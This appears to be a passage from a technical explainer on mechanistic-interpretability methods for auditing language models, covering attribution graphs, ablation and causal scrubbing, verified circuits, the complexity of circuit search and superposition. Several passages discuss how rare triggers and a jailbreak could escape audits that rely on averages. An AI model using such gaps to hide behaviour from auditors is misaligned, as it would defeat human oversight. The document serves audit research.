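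$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

This ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, so two paths that cancel each other both count as influential.

One of the graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features compute the last digit from 6 and 9, others estimate the size of the sum, and the two routes combine to give 95. Inverting the features for the last digit 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Inverting the features for the 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the last place would give 92. The graph therefore identified two largely separate routes, but it did not exactly predict the effect of disrupting one of them.

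These interventions also kept the attention weights frozen, so they can confirm a route through the frozen network but can't show whether changing a feature would have made a head attend somewhere else. The researchers typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass.

### How much the graphs explain

The error terms make the output match, however bad the transcoder is. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would pass this test, because the error terms would contain the entire output it was supposed to predict. It is more useful to measure how well the model works without the error terms.

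Ameisen and colleagues replaced every feedforward layer of the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, which has 10 million features, and let attention run normally. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or on which it was at least 80 per cent confident, so the prompts were harder than average text. Around 88 features were active per token, and the average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 per cent with 235 features active per token.

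Two further scores measure how much a graph depends on the error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose immediate inputs are mostly features. On one example prompt, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for transcoders that each covered a single layer.

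Pruning reduces completeness further. For an invented acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default setting kept 55 nodes and lowered completeness to 0.70, and the smallest version had 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. A graph small enough to understand therefore leaves out much of the computation.

The predicted effects were more reliable across fewer layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers changed a feature in both the frozen model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

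Many graphs were not useful at all. *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the work, reports that about 25 per cent of prompts produced satisfying insight. That is enough for exploratory research, where a researcher can try another prompt, but an auditor may need to explain one particular answer.

Unusual prompts are especially difficult to analyse. Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request. They also point out that inactive features can matter. Claude has features that lead it to decline questions, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining a hallucination requires explaining why these features stayed off, but the standard graph contains only active features.

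### Graphs for internal concepts and images

Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* introduced a library for building attribution graphs of open models. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

Most graphs explain why a model produced its next token, so they can miss information that the model represents but doesn't express in its output. For instance, a model may represent a quoted insult as toxic and still continue the surrounding report in neutral language. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) therefore traced a probe's score instead. They compared the features in the probe's graph with those in the next-token graph, and removed the features that appeared in only one of them.

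In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's graph reduced the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token. Removing those found only in the token's graph changed the token every time and left the score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the token in 25 per cent of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features for truthfulness hardly changed the probe's score. An auditor might therefore need separate graphs for what a model represents and what it outputs, but these results don't show that the two can always be separated.

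In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) extend the method to diffusion transformers, which produce an image by removing noise from it in several steps. Their main model, FLUX.1[schnell], has separate streams of vectors for text and image that interact through attention. They trained transcoders that take the denoising step into account, then added error terms and froze attention and normalisation as before. Each graph explains one feature at one layer, position and denoising step, not a whole image. Building a graph can take about 40 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and a typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes before the program combines positions and prunes the graph.

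Mazur and colleagues' interventions were a stricter test than Anthropic's in one respect, because attention ran normally and they judged the final image. In ten experiments, people compared images without knowing which ones came from the altered model. One of these experiments was an attempt to overcome the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that were simply active at the same time. To find their case studies, they inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test succeeded. The experiments support some of those hypotheses, but provide no evidence for the other routes in the graphs.

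### Explaining why a head attends where it does

Frozen attention can leave out the most interesting part of a computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that information about "Sally" came from the earlier occurrence of the name, but not why the model attended to it. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended shows the letter B moving from the correct option to the answer, but not how the model chose that option.

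The softmax is hard to decompose, but the score that enters it is simpler. It is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the query position's vector when the key position's vector is fixed, and the other way round. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write both vectors as sums of features. Leaving out a scaling constant, the score becomes

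$$s = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, \big(u_i^{\mathsf T} W_{QK}\, u_j\big) + \text{terms for biases and errors},$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are feature strengths at the query and key positions, $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers sort by size.

The method also calculates how much each attention head contributes to each edge in the graph. The number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method places features at every layer and considers one layer at a time. The disadvantage is that edges through feedforward layers are no longer exactly linear and may be even more specific to one prompt.

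In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads respond to features on "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features only where the heads compute their attention scores, and the model predicted common aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". They had to do this in about 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When they froze attention in the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They hypothesise that later heads normally compensate when an earlier one stops attending to the name. If so, freezing attention would exaggerate the importance of the changed heads, because it prevents the others from taking over.

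On the multiple-choice question, attention heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. The researchers tested this by suppressing the features on those tokens and adding them to the other options.

Explaining a score doesn't fully explain a weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at other positions. In the earlier example, the second token's weight would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 if its own score rose by 1.1 or if the first token's score fell by 1.1. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every position, but they have to look by hand for the other positions that have an important effect on the weight.

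Other researchers look for small subspaces instead of individual pairs of features. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts and calculates how much each contributes to an attention score. It also reports the part of the score left unexplained, so an auditor can see when the decomposition is inadequate.

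### Heads with one pattern for every input

Some heads distribute their attention in nearly the same way on every input. If an auditor could fix such a head's attention permanently, then on every prompt the head's output would be a linear function of the vectors it reads, and its attention would need no further explanation. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether heads can be fixed this way, although its aim was to make training more efficient.

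Researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads, and stopped halfway to record its attention weights on 32 texts. In the 36 heads whose weights varied least, they replaced the weights with a fixed pattern based on the average, then continued training. The pattern depends only on the positions of the tokens, but each head still mixes vectors that depend on the input.

After training, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 0.77 per cent higher than an ordinary model's. In a model with 1 billion parameters, fixing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 0.51 per cent, and fixing half raised it by 2.03 per cent. In the smaller model, choosing the heads at random nearly doubled the increase.

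These small losses depend on further training. When Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of the heads after training, without retraining the other weights, perplexity rose by 8.2 per cent. In Qwen3-4B, fixing a tenth of the heads without retraining changed accuracy on five tasks by between −1.13 and +0.33 percentage points, with an average of −0.37. Fixing more heads led to larger average losses.

A developer could use this method to build a model that is partly easier to audit. An auditor who fixes heads in a finished model is examining a different model, and would have to show that any conclusion carries over to the original. Average perplexity is poor evidence for this, because a head's attention could follow its usual pattern on nearly all text and change on a rare trigger. Three-quarters of the heads in the main experiments kept their ordinary attention, so the complete network remained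 nonlinear.

### From one prompt to the next

A verifier that fixes every ReLU unit as on or off gets a linear formula that holds for all inputs with that activation pattern. Frozen attention doesn't usually come with a region of this kind, since the weights can change with any small change in the input. For one head with numerical values, however, the error from frozen weights has a limit:

$$\Big|\sum_j (a_j - a_j^*)\,v_j\Big| \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_j |a_j - a_j^*| \; (v_{\max} - v_{\min}).$$

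In the two-token example, the limit is ½ × 0.5 × 4 = 1, which equals the actual error. To apply this limit to a whole region of inputs, an auditor would first need proven bounds on the attention weights there. Verifiers can compute such bounds, but so far they have had only partial success, even on very small transformers.

An auditor can instead repeat the analysis on many prompts and draw a statistical conclusion. If 1,000 prompts drawn at random all used the same route, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.3 per cent of prompts from the same distribution use a different one. But every prompt would need a readable graph and a successful intervention, and only about a quarter of Anthropic's graphs gave satisfying insight. The auditor would also learn little about rare failures, because features that respond only to a rare trigger will probably be inactive in all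 1,000 runs and therefore missing from the graphs.

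## Keeping a few components and replacing the rest

A researcher who suspects that a few components produce a behaviour can let them run normally and replace the activations of all the others. If the output barely changes, those components are a circuit for the behaviour. The researcher can test the same components on thousands of prompts, whereas a frozen linear map describes the network on only one prompt. The result depends on what replaces the other activations, how the researcher compares the outputs, and whether the network contains backup components.

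### Sufficient and necessary components

A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour after the researcher ablates everything else. It is necessary if ablating only the circuit destroys the behaviour. In practice, researchers call a circuit sufficient when its faithfulness, which measures how closely its outputs match the full network's, is above some threshold.

A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose that components $a$ and $b$ both copy an input bit $x$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Keeping either one alone reproduces the output, so each is sufficient. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so neither is necessary, but removing both leaves the output at 0. If the output is instead 1 only when both components are 1, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

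Removing components in pairs would reveal the backup in the first arrangement, but 100 components form 4,950 pairs. A behaviour with two backups requires testing 161,700 triples.

A backup may also stay inactive until something fails. Suppose $b$ is 1 only when $x$ is 1 and $a$ is 0. Since $a$ normally copies $x$, $b$ is 0 on every ordinary input, and a graph of active features would leave it out. But if the experimenter sets $a$ to 0, $b$ turns on when $x$ is 1 and the output stays correct. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Freezing $b$ at 0 would make $a$ look indispensable, as freezing the other heads may have done in the "Aunt Sally" example. The experimenter can freeze $b$ to measure what $a$ normally contributes, or leave it free to measure what the network would lose without $a$.

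### What to put in place of the other components

Researchers commonly replace an activation with zero (zero ablation), with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or with its value on another randomly chosen input (resampling ablation). Each method can give a different result.

Suppose that a component's activation $h$ is 2 on half of all inputs and 4 on the rest, and that the network outputs $|h - 3|$. The output is 1 for both values. Zero ablation sets $h$ to 0 and changes the output to 3, and mean ablation sets $h$ to 3 and changes the output to 0. With resampling, $h$ is still either 2 or 4, so the output stays at 1.

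Zero ablation tests whether the network would work without the component, and mean ablation tests whether a constant could replace it. Resampling tests whether the network uses the information the activation carries about the current input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues that researchers usually want to test for this use of information. Zero and mean ablation can put the network into states it never normally reaches, where its performance may rise or fall for unrelated reasons.

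Resampling can also produce unnatural combinations of activations, and its result depends on which inputs supply the replacements. Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the replacement activations come from the same sentence with different names, the test can identify the components that carry the names, but not those that determine that the next word should be a name, because both sentences need a name there.

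### Causal scrubbing

A circuit is a list of components, but a full explanation should also state what each one computes. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing as a test of such explanations. Researchers make every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right, then measure how well the network still performs.

In one of Redwood's examples, a network reads three numbers and predicts a label. The hypothesis is that component $A$ detects whether the first number is greater than 3, component $B$ does the same for the second number, and component $D$ reports whether at least one of them is. A fourth component, $C$, and the third number supposedly don't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test could go as follows:

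1. $D$ should report "yes". Choose a random input on which it should also report "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), $A$ should report "yes" and $B$ "no". Choose a random input for each that should give the same report, such as (4, 1, 9) for $A$ and (1, 2, 6) for $B$.
3. Compute $A$ with 4 as the first number and $B$ with 2 as the second. Take the numbers that shouldn't matter to them, and the activation of $C$, from other random inputs.
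4. Compute $D$ from these activations, and compare the network's prediction with the correct label for (5, 6, 7).

Repeating this many times gives an average loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Redwood reports it on a scale where 100 per cent is the original network's loss and 0 per cent is the loss with the correct labels shuffled.

Redwood applied the test to a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third head checks that the parentheses nest correctly throughout. The score was 88 per cent after adding a detailed account of how the first two heads work, 84 per cent after adding one for the third head instead, and 72 per cent with both. It was lower with both because a more specific hypothesis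 allows more replacements. One run could combine activations from up to 51 inputs.

These scores are hard to interpret. At a score of 72 per cent, the average loss was 1.22, but a program that ignores the string and always gives a 26 per cent chance of balance would have a loss of only 0.57. The network is usually very confident, so each mistake the replacements cause adds a lot to the loss. The hypothesis may still describe much of the mechanism, but the score doesn't measure how much.

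Redwood also tested an explanation of induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in the text predicts B after the next A. The usual simple explanation recovered only 35 per cent of a two-layer model's performance. The test helped the researchers find what this explanation had left out. The score rose to 86 per cent after they let the induction head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information from the first layer reach it, and treated three earlier heads separately.

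One of the developers later admitted that they were unsure what the percentages meant, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make a model fail. According to another comment from the team, the team abandoned interpretability research within a few months because of these results.

### Errors that cancel in the average

A false explanation can also get a perfect score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on artificial graphs with a known structure. The method usually identifies true hypotheses, but some false ones pass because the replacements improve performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, leaving the average unchanged. In an extreme case, a network always answers 1 and is right half the time. If the scrubbed network always answers 0, every answer is different, but it is still right half the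 time.

Comparing the outputs on each input would expose this error. Another option, suggested in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, is to let an adversary add claims to the hypothesis and then to report the worst score. The researchers expect this to avoid the problems in their main examples.

Even a perfect match on every input doesn't prove that a circuit is complete. Suppose that three components always have the same activation and the output is $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$. Keeping only $h_1$ reproduces the output exactly, but leaves out $h_2$, which adds to the output, and $h_3$, which subtracts from it. Similarly, in the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for sentences like the one about Mary and John, some heads lower the correct name's score. Leaving them out can make the remaining heads look more effective than they are.

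An average also hides rare failures. If a circuit matches the model on 999 prompts and has a KL divergence of 5 on another, the average is 0.005. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) therefore measures the divergence on a large sample of inputs and reports the maximum and the highest percentiles. This is more useful for an audit, but the sample may miss inputs with a much higher divergence.

### Circuits with proven error bounds

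For small networks, a verifier can cover every input in a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a circuit input-robust if its output stays close to the network's throughout a region $Z$:

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

Here $f_G$ is the network, $f_C$ is the circuit with all other components held constant, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed between their outputs. To prove the bound, the researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN to bound that difference.

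The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one component at a time, accepting a removal only if the verifier proves that the circuit stays within the bound. The researchers compared this with a version that only checks sampled inputs. The components were single units for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and convolutional filters (groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image) for the other datasets.

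| Dataset | Sampled: robust circuits | Sampled: average size | Verified: average size | Sampled: time | Verified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the verified circuits are robust by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so the guarantee mostly costs computing time.

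The researchers set the components outside these circuits to zero. They can also test a circuit by letting those components take any combination of activations that the network produces somewhere in the region. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits they found with ordinary zero or mean ablation passed this test. The verified circuits passed, but finding one for CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes on average. All these guarantees apply to small vision models and to the neighbourhoods of particular images, so they have the same limits as other verification results.

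A proven circuit may still contain unnecessary parts. In one example, six components have the values

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output combines all six in the same way and always equals $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ also gives $x_2$, and removing any one component breaks it. However, removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which works by itself. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ also computes $x_2$ and has no unnecessary parts, yet it shares no component with $\{v_1\}$. An auditor who finds one correct circuit therefore can't assume that it is the only one.

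Removing components one at a time is guaranteed to leave no unnecessary group of components if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that faithful circuits stay faithful when components are added, provided two conditions hold. The replacement values must cover at least the same region as the inputs, and any mixture of possible activations must also be possible. The second condition is hard to meet because real activations are usually related to one another.

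The researchers can also calculate a lower limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. They look for small groups of components where every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each group. A faithful circuit therefore can't be smaller than the smallest set that includes a component from every group. Some of the circuits they found were exactly that size, which proves that those circuits were as small as possible.

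Circuits that people find in language models have no such guarantee. According to *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, two known circuits could lose 20 per cent of their connections and still approximate the model about as well.

### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but there may be far too many candidates to check. A network of 1,000 units has about $8 \times 10^{12}$ possible circuits of five units. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study whether an algorithm can avoid most of this search in multilayer perceptrons. They find that, for most of the questions researchers ask, no algorithm can do so in the worst case.

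| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most $k$ units reproduce the output by themselves? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Can removing at most $k$ units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can clamping at most $k$ units to a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying at most $k$ activations from another run also transfer its output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
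| Do some $k$ units include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ units from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one unit that it can't lose | polynomial time | open |

The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is believed to be harder than NP. An algorithm for the first question has to find a circuit that works on every input, and even checking one candidate is hard. Adolfi and colleagues think this extra difficulty partly explains why circuits that match a model on a test dataset often fail on other inputs.

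The first five questions remain hard in the parameterised sense when the search is limited to small circuits (small $k$), even in shallow networks. An algorithm can try every set of $k$ units, but the exponent in its running time will probably have to grow with $k$. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one.

Checking for backups is easier if the auditor already has a short list of components to test. Ten components have only 1,024 subsets, so the auditor can remove each subset in turn and run the network on the given input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this remains tractable for all inputs if the network also has few input units. The auditor can also easily find units that respond to one set of examples and not to another by running the network and reading the activations. But as with a probe, a response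 doesn't prove that the unit affects the output.

The last question in the table is easy because the circuit may contain any number of unnecessary components. If the components are removed one at a time, the network works at the start and fails by the end, so at some point removing one more component must break it. Repeatedly halving the range can find such a point among 1,024 components in about ten checks. Adolfi and colleagues argue that common circuit-finding programs succeed mainly at this easier task, and so often return circuits with unnecessary components.

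Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, but think the experiments so far are evidence against this. For a given input, researchers can also translate the NP-complete questions into satisfiability problems, for which good solvers exist.

### Searching for units that force an output

Practical methods therefore rely on rules of thumb to narrow the search. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, use attribution graphs to look for a few units that can keep a model's next token the same when the prompt changes. Unlike a circuit test, their method leaves the rest of the network running on the changed prompt. It has four steps:

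1. Make variations of the prompt by deleting or replacing words, and build an attribution graph for each.
2. Record each unit's highest activation and its average contribution to the output. Multiply the highest activation by 6.5 to get the value at which to fix the unit.
3. Starting with the largest contributors, fix one more unit at a time, and keep it fixed only if the original token becomes more common across the variations. Stop when it appears at least 90 per cent of the time.
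4. Release any unit that isn't needed to stay above 90 per cent.

The share of variations that produce the original token is called the precision. If $r$ is the list of fixed units and their values, it is

$$\text{precision} = P_{x'}\big[f(x' \mid do(r)) = f(x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the original prompt and $x'$ a random variation.

Yu and colleagues tested WASD on Gemma-2-2B with 1,820 sentences for sentiment classification and 2,191 factual statements to complete. For comparison, they fixed the 3, 5 or 10 largest contributors in the attribution graph, multiplying their activations by whatever factor worked best. They also measured how much adding a neutral phrase such as "In fact," to the prompt changed the selected units, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no unit stayed the same).

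| Task | Method | Precision | Units fixed | Change in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | WASD | 91.9% | 1.53 on average | 0.048 |
| Sentiment | Largest contributors | 31.0–46.4% | 3–10 | 0.052–0.190 |
| Facts | WASD | 92.6% | 2.82 on average | 0.103 |
| Facts | Largest contributors | 48.0–50.3% | 3–10 | 0.212–0.260 |

WASD searches directly for high precision and stops once it reaches 90 per cent, so scores just above that are unsurprising. The more interesting result is that one to three units are usually enough. On the sentiment task, WASD is more stable than the ten largest contributors, but the difference is too small to be meaningful.

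In another test, Yu and colleagues used four Chinese prompts to find units that keep the output in Chinese, then fixed those units while the model completed English sentences. The model continued in Chinese 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent when the prompt asked for Chinese and 14.8 per cent when they fixed the largest contributors instead.

Being able to force an output doesn't show how the network normally produces it. Suppose three units each have activations between 0 and 1, and the output is 1 if the activations sum to at least 2. Fixing the first unit at 6.5 guarantees an output of 1, but on ordinary inputs that unit can never do this alone. WASD fixes units at values far above any activation it has recorded, so the units it identifies can force the output but may not be the ones that normally determine it.

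### Whether a task has its own circuit

An auditor who wants to monitor or remove a behaviour needs a circuit that stays the same across prompts for that behaviour and isn't used for everything else. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested both in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters each. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science questions.

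For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's components with a fast approximation to activation patching and kept the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of the prompts. They then set this circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any large part of a model can do damage, so they repeated the test with a random set that had the same number of components of each type.

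They did all this twice, once with whole attention heads and feedforward blocks as the components, and once with the individual units inside the feedforward blocks. The two figures in the last two rows of the table come from different ways of ranking the components.

| | Heads and blocks | Individual units |
|---|---|---|
| Number in a model | 234–1,188 | 229,376–350,208 |
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
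| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit, compared with other tasks' circuits | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent, and for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing a random set. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own, so damage alone is poor evidence that a circuit is specific to its task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were feedforward blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text. The model probably needs these shared components for almost anything it does.

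Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in the addition circuit but not in the circuit paired with it, the model lost 95 per cent of its accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

Individual units gave more specific circuits, but few of them recurred from prompt to prompt. Removing the recurring units left accuracy unchanged on the sentences about names. On the other tasks, it usually hurt performance a lot, even though these units were only a small part of what the model used on any one prompt.

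The ranking method strongly affected which components ended up in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number in either. With heads and blocks as the components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The resemblance between two circuits can therefore reflect the method that found them more than the task.

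In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits of individual units and only slightly more consistent. This is little evidence that features offer a compromise between whole blocks and single units.

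## Whether a few internal variables carry the computation

A circuit test shows whether a few components can produce the right output after researchers ablate the rest of the network. To work through a network case by case, an auditor instead needs a few variables whose values contain everything about the input that affects the output. The auditor could then group inputs by those values and treat each group as one case.

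### Measuring what a set of variables leaves out

Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the output and $S$ the activations of a small set of components. The conditional mutual information

$$I(X;Y \mid S) = \sum_{s} P(s) \sum_{x,y} P(x,y \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y \mid s)}{P(x \mid s)\,P(y \mid s)}$$

is the average number of bits that the full input still reveals about the output to someone who already knows $S$. If it is zero, $S$ screens off the input from the output, just as the weather screened off one sensor from the other in the alarm example. Most networks compute $S$ and $Y$ from $X$ without any randomness. The expression then equals $H(Y \mid S)$, the uncertainty about the output that remains after learning $S$.

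A group of variables can determine the output even when no single one of them helps predict it. Suppose that a network reads two random bits, copies each into a hidden unit, and outputs their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Knowing both hidden units removes the output's one bit of uncertainty, but knowing only one removes none of it. A program that ranked units by how well each one predicts the output would therefore put these two at the bottom. Testing pairs would find them but could miss larger groups with the same property. For example, if the output depends on whether ten random bits contain an odd number of 1s, knowing nine of them doesn't help predict it.

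Researchers estimate $H(Y \mid S)$ by training a predictor that sees only $S$. Apart from sampling error, the predictor's average log loss can't be lower than $H(Y \mid S)$, so a loss of 0.05 bits shows that $S$ leaves out at most 0.05 bits of information about $Y$. A high loss doesn't prove that $S$ leaves out a lot, because a better predictor may exist.

A score near zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. The output unit gets a perfect score, and so does any complete layer of a plain feedforward network, though neither makes the audit easier. In the earlier network with two copies of one bit, $h_1$ gets a perfect score even though the output never depends on it. Because the score is an average, rare errors barely change it. If $S$ predicts a yes-or-no output perfectly except on one input in ten million, where a trigger reverses the answer, $H(Y \mid S)$ is only about 0.0000025 bits.

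### Chains of likely steps

In logic, a Craig interpolant for "A implies B" is a statement $I$ such that A implies $I$, $I$ implies B, and $I$ mentions only variables that A and B share. McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, adapts the idea to networks. $A$ is now a fact about the input, $B$ is the network's prediction, and $I$ is a short statement about a hidden layer, such as "unit 42 is at most 0.2 and unit 76 is at least 3.5". It must satisfy

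$$P(I \mid A) \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad P(B \mid I) \ge \alpha.$$

McMillan tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. For a given image, the program finds a suitable threshold for each of the 4,732 units in a layer, keeps the condition that best predicts the network's answer, and adds conditions until the precision reaches 98 per cent. For images of a seven, 3.2 conditions were enough on average. But each set of conditions held for only about 12 per cent of the images that the network classified as sevens, so it describes only one kind of seven.

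The two inequalities seem to imply that $A$ makes $B$ likely. In fact,

$$P(B \mid A) \;\ge\; P(I \mid A)\,P(B \mid I, A),$$

and the last factor equals $P(B \mid I)$ only if $A$ and $B$ are independent given $I$. With that assumption the bound is $\alpha^2$. McMillan calls the assumption unwarranted, and without it the chain can fail completely. Suppose that a refusal feature is active on 1,000 prompts ($I$) and the model refuses 950 of them ($B$). Twenty of the prompts contain a certain jailbreak ($A$), and all twenty are among the other 50. Then

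$$P(I \mid A) = 1, \qquad P(B \mid I) = 0.95, \qquad P(B \mid A) = 0.$$

A weaker bound holds without any assumption:

$$P(B \mid A) \;\ge\; P(I \mid A) - \big(1 - P(B \mid I)\big)\,\frac{P(I)}{P(A)}.$$

If $A$ covered 500 of the 1,000 prompts, this would guarantee a refusal rate of at least 90 per cent. With 20 prompts, the right-hand side is −1.5, which guarantees nothing. The chain is therefore reliable for common kinds of input but can be uninformative for rare ones, so for those the auditor has to measure $P(B \mid I, A)$ directly.

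The independence assumption can also be too pessimistic. McMillan extended the chain back to the image, using conditions on an average of 12.4 of the 784 pixels. Multiplying the precisions of the steps gave an estimate of 92 per cent, but the measured precision on new images was 99.6 per cent. This figure covers only 49 per cent of the 1,000 chains, since the others didn't apply to any of the 40,000 test images. McMillan also stresses that these explanations are statistical. The units in an interpolant may merely correlate with the output, and their success in predicting it with only three units suggests that the layer stores the same information many times.

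### Why a few units are seldom enough

Digit recognition has only ten possible answers. A language model has to represent far more properties than it has units in a layer, and superposition is the usual explanation of how it can. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, state the standard model exactly. An activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

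$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i\, d_i ,$$

where the number of directions $c$ is much larger than the number of dimensions, no two directions overlap by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, and only a few of the weights $z_i$ are nonzero at any time.

Two units can store three features this way, if the directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad d_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad d_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

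When only the second feature is active, multiplying the activation by $d_2$ gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the other directions gives −½, which a ReLU turns into 0. So the network can tell the features apart as long as it uses both units. An auditor who looks only at the first unit sees −½ for both the second feature and the third. If the second and third are active together, each reads only ½, so the scheme depends on features rarely being active at the same time.

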